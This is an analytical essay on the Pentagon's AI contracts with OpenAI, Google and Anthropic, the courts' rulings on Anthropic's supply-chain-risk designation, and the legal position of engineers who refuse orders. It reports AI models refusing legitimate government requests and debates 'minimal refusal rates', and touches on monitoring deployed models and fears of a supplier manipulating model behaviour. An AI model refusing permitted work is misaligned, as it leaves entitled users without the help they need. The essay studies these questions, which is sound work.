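| Who can see use | OpenAI says it can check that its limits hold; how much its staff see is not public | Not public | Anthropic could not see users' requests |
| Company veto | None published, apart from control of the safety stack | None | No technical means of stopping a use |
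| Breach by the government | OpenAI may terminate the contract | Experts doubt that the limits bind the government | The limits were purely contractual; the remedies are not public |

OpenAI announced a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but its published clause is narrower. The clause bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that select their own targets, so the clause alone might not stop the model from directing an approved one. OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud, because it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large for something like a drone. A model in the cloud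 could still help draw up the target list before the drone takes off.

After public criticism, OpenAI announced another clause on 2 March. It bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate" tracking, even with data bought from commercial brokers. But it doesn't cover a model that gathers information on Americans by mistake. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

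OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies in force when the parties agreed to it, even if those later change. President Trump has since ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The published text gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing but gives no date in the clause on human control, so outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's reading.

They can't confirm much else either. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the revised agreement. The Intercept (2026) noted that month that OpenAI had released only snippets of it. In September, an OpenAI spokesman said the signed agreement contained the company's restrictions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

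Google's terms give its safety staff less leverage. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and had committed to modify safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Nolan that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, but warned that its unpublished parts might undermine this. Google did not comment to Nolan, but told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. About a thousand employees signed a letter against military use of Google's technology.

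On these accounts, a cleared researcher at Google could argue against loosening a filter but could not refuse on the company's behalf.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models, and told the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

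Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". The company also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a kind of accident that OpenAI's clause does not cover.

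Safety engineers are qualified to judge whether Claude can reliably identify a target, and tests could prove Amodei wrong. Anthropic's staff have no special standing on the political question of whether the law lets the government learn too much about its citizens. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It was free to turn down a contract for that reason, but this is not a finding about safety.

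### The Defense Department's reasons

The department's main objection was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and said that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Chauncey Starr's objection to letting experts decide for the public applies equally to a supplier that forbids a lawful use.

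Officers also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander under attack may not have time to call. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but having to call for exceptions would still be awkward.

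The department's doubts later grew when an Anthropic executive, during an active military operation, made a comment to a software supplier questioning the use of Claude. Michael cited the comment as evidence of a hostile attitude. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task. Safety staff have to ask such questions, but an officer who hears one during an operation may reasonably wonder whether the AI company is about to withdraw its support.

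Michael also argued that large models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that a supplier the department couldn't trust might hide biases in a model, let it degrade as new data came in, or change its behaviour during a battle. He said that trust had broken down partly because Anthropic had taken private negotiations to the press. In September he told reporters that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading model can change from month to month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael wanted several suppliers instead.

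On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had not raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

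Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

### What the courts decided

The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and a different court reviewed each designation. The district court in California reviewed the one made under the statute that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In August, the court ruled that this designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The judge accepted that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

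The court found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a deployed model. A deployed copy of Claude cannot change on its own, and the company cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued mainly that it did not trust the company.

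In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic itself builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped tasks government users had requested. The dispute over the live operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation.

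Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings interpret different statutes, but they also differ on what makes a supplier a risk. The California judge asked whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after handing it over. The majority in Washington also considered the restrictions that the company had trained into the model beforehand. A refusal that safety researchers train into a model for good reasons can therefore later help to show that their employer is a risk. A company that has accepted "any lawful use" is probably less likely to be found a risk, since the majority also relied on Anthropic's refusal to sign.

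On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Department of War's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably take the case.

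Michael said on 10 September that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that it would move the rest by the end of the month.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests also makes them refuse some harmless ones. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to adapt the service to the agency's work. The Defense Department later cited the incident as a reason to worry about Claude.

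Military users are likely to encounter more refusals of this kind. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That is a sensible response to a member of the public, but it would obstruct an officer planning a lawful strike.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the document, also numbered P00003.

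OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. It says the department proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract doesn't include it. A department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to check. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard this, and said days later that it was not the final version. He promised the correct document but gave no date. The contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all the text in that section. The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.

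The denials may well be true, since officials sometimes release the wrong file. But even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for models that rarely refuse. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean models that rarely refuse legitimate requests, which would be reasonable to want.

An engineer could satisfy the phrase in either way. Suppose users send 10,000 requests, and the model ought to refuse 50 of them.

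| Version of the model | Needless refusals | Correct refusals | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 45 of 50 | 4.45% |
| Retrained carefully | 100 | 45 of 50 | 1.45% |
| Retrained carelessly | 140 | 5 of 50 | 1.45% |

Careful retraining eliminates 300 unwarranted refusals without reducing safety. Careless retraining eliminates 260, but the model also carries out 40 more requests that it should have refused. Both result in the same overall refusal rate, which would be lowest for a model that never refused anything.

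The engineer therefore has to measure needless and correct refusals separately. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about five that the model should refuse, far too few to tell whether it refuses 90% of such requests or 70%. So testers have to write bad requests themselves, and someone has to decide which requests are bad.

For a consumer product, the company can decide when its model should refuse a request. In classified work, the answer may depend on facts the company lacks, such as who gave an order or what another sensor shows. Suppose an officer asks a language model to rank for attack the vehicles that a drone video model has flagged. If analysts have already checked every vehicle, a refusal only wastes time. But if nobody has checked the flags, and they come from footage of snow, where the video model is untested, a refusal may be the last check before a strike on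 a civilian truck. The officer could word the request the same way in both cases.

A refusal is also a crude safeguard. The engineer could train the language model to do the ranking and warn that nobody has tested the flags in winter, or could make the software withhold the ranking until an analyst has approved each vehicle. The model can then refuse less often and still be safe, because the warning or the analyst's approval serves as the check.

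### What a researcher "in the loop" can do

If a unit started using OpenAI's model to turn the winter flags into target lists, with no analyst checking the vehicles, a cleared researcher would first have to notice. If the network carries 100,000 requests a day and the company's classifiers mark 1% of them for review, one person spending a minute on each would need almost 17 hours. Whether the researcher notices therefore depends heavily on what the classifiers look for.

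Under Anthropic's terms, its staff would not have noticed. The government's version of Claude had a monitor that recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not stop anything. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

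The researcher would sensibly start with the official responsible for the programme, who has the right access and may know that another sensor confirms each vehicle. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the researcher can go to a manager at the company, but only one cleared for the same programme. The researcher's legal protection from retaliation depends partly on who receives the report.

Colleagues without a clearance can't hear about the unit, the footage or the target lists, even if they trained the model. The researcher may be able to reproduce the fault with public photographs of trucks in snow and ask these colleagues to work on that, provided a security officer agrees that the exercise reveals nothing. That could lead to a better model, but it wouldn't give an uncleared executive enough information to decide whether the company should stay in the contract.

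OpenAI could update a classifier to block the requests, but a sudden block could leave soldiers without a tool they rely on, which is what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. The department appears to have accepted that OpenAI has a technical power it condemned in Anthropic, although the district court found that Anthropic never had it. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had agreed to all lawful uses and Anthropic had not.

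OpenAI could also terminate the contract, but only if the government has broken its terms. The published text gives the researcher one good argument, because it requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo rigorous testing "in realistic environments before deployment", and nobody has tested the vehicle model in snow. The argument is weaker if the vehicle model doesn't count as part of a weapon system. Google reportedly has no veto, so the researcher could only try to persuade there.

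Several facts would show how much power OpenAI's researchers really have. Neither the company nor the department has made public:

- whether the researchers can read users' requests or see only summaries
- who receives their reports
- whether they can suspend a use while somebody investigates it
- whether the department can object to a change in the safety stack
- who decides that the government has broken the contract

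A researcher without any of these powers can still send the finding in writing to the official who accepted the risk. If the official reads it and continues, the company's engineers will still be expected to keep the model running, and the researcher has to decide whether to go on helping them.

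## Refusing an order or a task

People refuse orders on three grounds, and American law treats each differently. The order may require them to break the law (an unlawful order), conflict with their personal moral or religious beliefs (conscientious objection), or violate the standards of their profession (professional refusal). Professional refusal does not depend on private beliefs, so a doctor who supports a war can still refuse to sign a false medical certificate for a soldier.

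An engineer working on the model that flags vehicles in drone video could have any of these grounds for refusing. If a commander orders the engineer to report that the model wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles in winter, when nobody has measured the rate, obeying would probably be a crime. An engineer who thinks machines should never help to choose targets has an objection of conscience, which better tests wouldn't remove. One who is willing to work on targeting but won't vouch for a model that nobody has tested in snow has a professional objection, which three months of winter tests could remove.

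### Unlawful orders

Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is punishable by up to five years' confinement, or by death in time of war. Nobody has to obey an unlawful order, but courts-martial presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys one risks a judge ruling that it was.

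The presumption that orders are lawful doesn't cover a manifestly unlawful order. A soldier who shoots prisoners can't escape conviction by citing orders, because any person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was criminal. In less obvious cases, obeying is legally safer than refusing. Good faith is a defence for a soldier who obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful, but usually not for one who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful.

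Civil servants have more protection. A federal statute forbids most agencies to punish an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation. The protection was once narrower. Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he believed this would break procurement regulations, and his superiors took away his contract duties. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the law protected only employees who refused to violate a statute. Congress extended the protection to rules and regulations the next year.

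An engineer who refused to skip the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires could argue that the directive is a rule. The argument would fail if an official had validly waived the requirement, because skipping the tests would no longer violate the directive. For other orders, a civil servant must generally obey first and complain later, unless obeying would be clearly dangerous or cause irreparable harm. The statute also does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

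Employees of contractors and AI companies depend mainly on state law for protection. Courts in most states limit an employer's freedom to fire a worker for refusing to commit a crime. The worker has to sue after being fired, though, and may struggle to prove the case if the evidence is classified.

### Objections of conscience

The US armed forces recognise people as conscientious objectors only if they oppose all war. In the leading case, *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the exemption from the draft covered only people opposed to "war in any form". Guy Gillette was willing to fight in defence of the country or in a United Nations peacekeeping operation, but not in Vietnam. He was a selective objector, meaning someone who objects to a particular war, weapon or task. The Court thought officials would struggle to judge selective objectors'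 claims fairly, since these can depend on political opinions and on facts that change during a war.

The armed forces apply the same test to members who develop objections after joining. A successful applicant gets a discharge or non-combatant duties. An officer who accepts war but objects to autonomous weapons, or to one targeting model, doesn't qualify.

Civilians can be more selective, provided that the belief behind their refusal is religious or has a similar place in their lives. Opposition to a government's foreign policy doesn't qualify. Federal civil rights law requires employers to accommodate qualifying beliefs unless doing so would impose substantial costs on the business. Moving an engineer from a targeting project to a logistics project might be easy at a large company but harder on a classified contract with only two cleared engineers.

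The Supreme Court accepted a fine distinction of this kind in 1981. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry until his employer closed his department and moved him to one that made turrets for tanks. He was willing to produce steel that might end up in a weapon, but not to make the weapon, so he quit. The Court held that judges should not call the line he drew unreasonable and that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, but it did not give him a right to keep the job.

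German law protects selective objection by serving soldiers. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because his superiors could not rule out that it would support the Iraq war. A disciplinary court demoted him to captain. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him, holding that the constitution's protection of conscience applied to an officer even if he did not oppose all war. He had to show that he had made a serious moral decision he felt bound to follow, and the army then had to offer him other work that his conscience allowed.

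An American court-martial would probably have convicted Pfaff. But the German rule protects moral conviction, not technical judgement. An engineer who had no moral objection to the vehicle model but thought it was inadequately tested would have to present a professional doubt as a moral one to be protected.

### Objections based on professional standards

American law gives professional refusal the least support. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order, and there is no general exception for professional codes. Military clinicians can ask for recusal, but engineers in uniform have no equivalent procedure. A civil servant who refuses an order on professional grounds is protected only if the professional standard is also a law, rule or regulation.

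The best-known case in private employment is that of Grace Pierce, a doctor and research director at Ortho Pharmaceutical in the 1970s. She refused to take a liquid medicine into human trials because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. After the company removed her from the project, she resigned and sued. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court said that a professional code could sometimes express public policy, and that firing someone for obeying it would then be wrongful. Pierce still lost, because scientists disagreed about saccharin and the company could not begin the trials until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed them.

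An engineer worried about snow would have similar difficulties, because nobody knows the winter error rate and a senior official has yet to review the risk. The court was willing to protect a professional who refuses to breach a clear rule, but safety engineers are more often asked to proceed despite doubts.

| Position | Order is unlawful | Conscience forbids it | Profession forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
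| Officer | May refuse, but risks conviction if the order is lawful | Discharge or other duties only for those who oppose all war | No general protection; clinicians can request recusal |
| Civil servant | Statutory protection, except in intelligence agencies | Accommodation of religious and similar beliefs | Protected only if the standard is also a law, rule or regulation |
| Employee of a contractor or AI company | In most states, can sue if dismissed for refusing to commit a crime | Accommodation of religious and similar beliefs | Some courts may enforce a clear code |

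### Captain Levy and the Special Forces medics

Howard Levy, a dermatologist from Brooklyn (not the Levy who wrote with Sidel), began active duty at Fort Jackson, South Carolina, in July 1965. His hospital trained Special Forces aidmen, soldiers who gave medical care in the field. As the government's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court, a colonel ordered Levy to set up and run the aidmen's dermatology training. Levy read the written order, said he understood it and refused to obey because of his medical ethics.

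Levy objected to how the aidmen would use the training. His lawyer argued that they were soldiers first and medics second, and that they would treat Vietnamese villagers to win them over. Levy called this "another tool of political persuasion", according to *This Day In History*. Some of the French doctors in the Sahel later described treating villagers for similar reasons. Levy's refusal was also political. He had urged black soldiers not to serve in Vietnam, because they faced discrimination at home and the most dangerous work in the war. He had also called Special Forces troops "killers of peasants". The Army charged him over these statements as well as for disobedience.

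At the court-martial in May 1967, the American Civil Liberties Union, which defended him, also argued that the order was unlawful. It used what it describes as a Nuremberg defence, which holds that soldiers may refuse orders that would help others commit war crimes. Colonel Earl Brown, who ruled on questions of law at the trial, agreed to hear evidence for this argument without the ten officers who would decide the verdict. His lawyers had one extra day to find witnesses and produced three, including a former Special Forces sergeant, according to an account quoted in Zinn Education Project's *Army Captain Howard Levy Refuses to Train Green Berets During Vietnam War*.

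Witnesses testified that South Vietnamese forces had committed atrocities against prisoners with the knowledge of American Special Forces, NZPA-Reuter's *Court Throws Out Evidence* reported at the time. But Brown found no evidence "that would render this order to train aidmen illegal", according to Time magazine. Nobody had shown that the aidmen took part in crimes or used their medical training to commit them.

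The court convicted Levy and sentenced him to three years' hard labour, dismissal from the Army and loss of all pay. He served more than two years. In the *Levy v. Parker Brief of Petitioner*, his lawyers continued to argue that the order violated "accepted standards of medical ethics". They also said that the colonel had pursued a court-martial after reading an intelligence dossier about Levy's political beliefs.

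A federal appeals court overturned the conviction in 1973 because it found the military laws against unbecoming conduct and disorder too vague. The Supreme Court reinstated it the next year by five votes to three. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Parker v. Levy*, the Court held that military necessity outweighed individual constitutional rights in the armed forces. But the justices ruled only on the charges for speech and did not settle whether medical ethics can excuse disobedience.

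Levy's case is a poor test of refusal on professional grounds alone, because he also had political and legal reasons. A court that believed his professional reasons could still have punished him for acting on his political ones. The rule he relied on was also vague. Many doctors would have seen nothing wrong with teaching a soldier to treat a rash, so Levy had to convince the court that the lesson was wrong because of what the soldier might later do with it.

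### The Navy nurse at Guantanamo Bay

In 2014 a Navy nurse at Guantanamo Bay refused to continue force-feeding detainees on hunger strike. The refusal became public that July, when a Syrian detainee described it to his lawyer by telephone. According to the detainee, the nurse took part at first but changed his mind after seeing the feedings and talking to the prisoners. A military spokesman confirmed that a medical staff member had been unwilling to carry out the procedure. He said the person had temporary duties elsewhere and that medical operations had not suffered.

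The nurse could cite a more specific rule than Levy could, because medical associations had already told doctors not to force-feed competent hunger strikers. He also refused to perform a procedure himself, whereas Levy refused to teach people who might misuse their training. As far as the public record shows, the nurse neither told other staff to disobey nor campaigned against the war.

The Navy still threatened him with prosecution and discharge. The American Nurses Association, joined by human rights organisations, demanded that the Navy not punish him for following nursing ethics. Rubenstein and colleagues credit these protests with making the Navy relent after almost a year. During that time, the Defense Health Board issued its advice on excusing clinicians.

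The outcome suggests that a professional association can protect a member when the rule is specific and the refusal is narrow. But no court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and the outcome didn't create a legal right to refuse. Another nurse who refused might not get similar support, and might face a commander more willing to prosecute.

### The Google engineers who would not build an air gap

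In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud business declined to build an air gap, a security feature that physically separates some computers from the rest of a network. Google needed the air gap to compete for sensitive government contracts. Bloomberg reported in June that executives had postponed the feature after the refusal, and that the engineers had become heroes to colleagues who opposed military work.

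The engineers objected on grounds of conscience to the customers who would use the air gap. They had no professional objection, since an air gap makes a system harder to attack and no engineering standard forbids building one. Google had no general legal duty to accept their objection, but it needed their skills, and thousands of its other employees were protesting against its part in Maven at the same time.

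Their success was temporary. Amazon and Microsoft could already offer the government similar security, so the Defense Department had other suppliers. It included Google in a large cloud contract in December 2022, and in April 2026 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified networks. Refusal by a few employees can make a project harder to carry out, but it doesn't bind the company after they leave or management changes its mind.

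### The demand by DeepMind staff

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to turn this sort of informal leverage into a written right. In May 2026, they asked the company to recognise two unions. Their demands included "the individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds", according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. They also wanted an independent ethics body, and they wanted Google to restore its abandoned commitment not to make AI for weapons or surveillance that violates accepted norms.

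The 98% vote was among existing members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind, and there was no vote of all employees, as Nolan (2026) made clear in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Some headlines nevertheless announced that the staff had voted to unionise. Later that month, DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union described the demand as a "right of moral refusal".

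On 1 December, the 1,200 London employees were still waiting to vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that, according to staff, the company was arguing that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. That argument has some basis, because when a British tribunal forces an employer to recognise a union, bargaining by default covers pay, hours and holidays. An employer can agree to discuss more, so the staff may win the ballot and still need DeepMind's consent to negotiate a right of refusal.

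Without such a right, employees improvise. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, combined sick leave with holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its classified deal. She resigned in October.

The unions' wording would help someone like Liguori, who objects morally to military work. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* similarly described a right to abstain from work that violates an employee's "ethical or moral beliefs". A safety researcher who supports the Pentagon deal but won't approve an inadequate test would have a weaker claim. The researcher could argue that approving the test would be dishonest and therefore immoral, but a manager might reply that the request was only for a decision on limited evidence. A clause about professional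 judgement would cover this case better.

### An argument for professional refusal

Safety engineers can't base a right of refusal on loyalty to a patient. The strongest basis they do have is the purpose of their signature:

1. An engineer who signs a safety finding assures other people that a competent person believes it.
2. Officials who can't check the finding themselves need this assurance to be sincere.
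3. If a superior can punish engineers for withholding a signature, officials can no longer tell whether a signature is sincere.
4. An official with the proper authority can accept the risk and field the system without the signature.
5. Therefore, superiors should not be able to punish an engineer for refusing to sign a finding that the engineer doesn't believe.

The first two premises are true of test reports and hazard ratings, but not of every document an engineer handles. For example, an engineer who signs for the delivery of a laptop is not assuring anyone that it is safe. The right should therefore cover only statements of professional judgement.

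Suppose engineers review 100 test reports, of which 80 are sound and 20 have serious gaps. Engineers who are free to refuse sign 76 of the sound reports and two of the bad ones, so a signed report has a less than 3% chance of being bad. If engineers have to sign every report, the chance is 20%, and an official learns nothing from the signature. These numbers are invented, but the official gains whenever engineers are better than chance at spotting bad reports.

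By the same figures, engineers wrongly refuse to sign four sound reports. If each refusal blocked a system, soldiers would wait for four good tools. The fourth premise is meant to prevent this, since the official can read the engineer's reasons, ask for a second opinion and go ahead. If a rule requires the engineer's signature, refusal becomes a veto, and Starr's objection to experts who decide for the public applies. Such a rule would need an override before engineers could fairly have the right to refuse.

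Engineers could also use a professional refusal to hide a moral one. Someone who opposes all drone strikes might keep demanding one more test. A simple safeguard is to require the engineer to state in writing what evidence would be enough. A command can act on or dispute an answer such as "Test 2,000 vehicles in snow." An engineer who can't name any sufficient evidence probably has a different objection, and should make it openly.

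#### Someone else will sign

People often object that refusing a task achieves nothing, because someone more compliant will take over. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought this was too simple a reason to conclude that George must take the job, because George's own commitments also matter.

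The reply is a serious objection to refusing to work, because a careful engineer who leaves the vehicle project may make it more dangerous. It is a weaker objection to refusing to sign, since the engineer stays on the project. If a colleague studies the evidence and sincerely believes the finding, the command has a legitimate second opinion. If the colleague signs without believing it, the finding is still unreliable.

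An engineer's refusal must reach the official who accepts the risk. The Challenger engineers' full objections never reached the officials who approved the launch. A useful right to refuse would therefore require the command to attach the engineer's reasons to the report, even if somebody else signs it.

#### Discipline

Armed forces have better reasons than most employers to insist on obedience. A unit under fire can't stop to debate an order, and commanders worry that letting people refuse work in an office will weaken the habit of obeying in the field. They may also fear, as the Supreme Court did in *Gillette*, that they would face many claims they couldn't judge fairly.

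However, an engineer usually has days or weeks to sign a test report, and no military position is lost while a commander reads the objection. The Guantanamo nurse refused a more urgent task, and the command reassigned him, by its own account without disrupting medical work. One case is weak evidence, but the US armed forces already forbid interference with the independent advice of their top lawyers, so they accept that general obedience is compatible with independent judgement on some questions.

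This reply justifies only a narrow right to refuse. An engineer on a ship under attack who refuses to repair a failing missile-defence system endangers everyone aboard, even if the repair would fall short of a professional standard. The engineer could instead make the repair, record that it is temporary and later refuse to certify it as complete.

### The winter test report

The engineer's position depends on what is in the report. Suppose first that the command wants it to give a false winter error rate of 2%. An officer who knowingly signs a false official document to deceive commits an offence under Article 107 of the military code. Federal law also makes it a crime for anyone, including an employee of a contractor or an AI company, to knowingly make a materially false statement to the government. All four groups of safety engineers can therefore refuse the order as unlawful, without needing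 a special right for their profession.

A report that gives the 2% rate for clear weather and doesn't mention snow is a harder case to judge. Every sentence in it may be true, but a reader who plans to use the model in winter will probably draw a false conclusion, and the engineer may know of that plan. Whether the omission is a crime could depend on the engineer's intent and on the reporting rules. A right of professional refusal would be most valuable here, because the engineer could be certain that the report was misleading but unsure whether it was illegal.

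The engineer should offer wording that they would sign. Adding one sentence, such as "Nobody has tested this model in snow," might be enough. This requires no extra testing, so the command can still have the system in three weeks, and a commander can hardly cite the schedule as a reason to reject the sentence.

If the report states the gap plainly, the command's plan to field the model anyway gives the engineer no professional reason to refuse to sign. By signing, the engineer confirms only that the report is accurate. An engineer who thinks the decision is reckless can attach a dissent and recommend delay.

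An engineer could go much further and refuse to work on the model, for example by declining to install it, fix its faults or monitor its errors. That could bring a court-martial or dismissal, depending on who employs the engineer. Soldiers would also lose the person best placed to notice when the error rate rises with the first snow. An engineer with a moral objection to the project would do better to ask for a transfer while there is time to train a replacement.

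The case for refusing is stronger if the unit starts attacking every flagged vehicle without checking it. On the assumed winter figures, most of those strikes would hit civilians. An engineer who knew this and kept tuning the model could be helping with indiscriminate attacks, and having signed the test report honestly would not excuse continuing.

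## Engineering licences and codes of ethics

An engineer who won't sign a misleading test report usually has only personal judgement to cite, but a licensed engineer can sometimes cite a rule that the state enforces. A licence is official permission to practise a profession, while a code of ethics sets out how members of a professional body should behave. Both define a standard of practice, but a licence also reserves certain acts for licence holders, and a board can revoke the licence of anyone who falls below the standard.

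### What a stamp adds to a signature

Each American state licenses engineers as Professional Engineers. The usual requirements are an accredited degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years' experience, a second exam and recommendations from licensed engineers, according to Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002). Hundreds of people may help design a bridge, but only the engineer who authorises the design for submission to the state needs a licence. That engineer puts a personal stamp on the documents and is legally liable for them.

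An engineer whose stamp is required can refuse a manager by citing a rule that binds every other licensed engineer too. Without such a rule, the refusal becomes an argument about the engineer's attitude. The manager can dismiss the engineer, but can't use the design until another licence holder stamps it, and that person would risk the same penalty. Licensing therefore partly answers the objection that someone else will sign.

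It works only under certain conditions:

- the law requires a licensed engineer's signature on that kind of document
- the profession has a standard clear enough to show that signing would breach it
- the board would probably punish an engineer who signed anyway

A manager who knows that one of these is missing has little reason to give way.

The standard also has to cover the problem the engineer faces. The NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which an engineer was asked to certify that arms storage rooms on a military base complied with regulations. The board treated this as a question of competence, because the NSPE's code forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects they don't know. That rule would help a software tester whose command asked them to certify a fuse, but not an expert on the model that flags vehicles in drone video, who is competent to judge its error rate in winter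 but lacks the data.

### Why most military AI staff have no licence

American law doesn't generally require a licensed engineer to sign the test report for a military AI system. When Knight and Leveson investigated in 2001, nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies or the federal government from licensing. Those exemptions cover most officers, civil servants, contractors' engineers and AI company staff.

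States have limited power over federal staff because the Constitution generally prevents them from regulating the federal government's work. Congress can require federal staff to hold a licence. It requires military doctors to hold a state licence to treat patients, but it has no equivalent rule for engineers who test AI weapons.

Many computing professionals didn't want licences either. In the late 1990s, the Texas licensing board asked for help setting exams for software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, said in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from a committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

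Knight and Leveson chaired a task force that advised the ACM on licensing software engineers, and its members unanimously opposed the idea. The exam on engineering fundamentals covered chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and students who prepared for it would have had little time left for computer science. In most states the licence didn't distinguish between branches of engineering, so it wouldn't have shown that the holder knew anything about software. The task force also couldn't tell who on a large project should need a licence, because coders, testers, managers and the people who write the requirements all affect safety.

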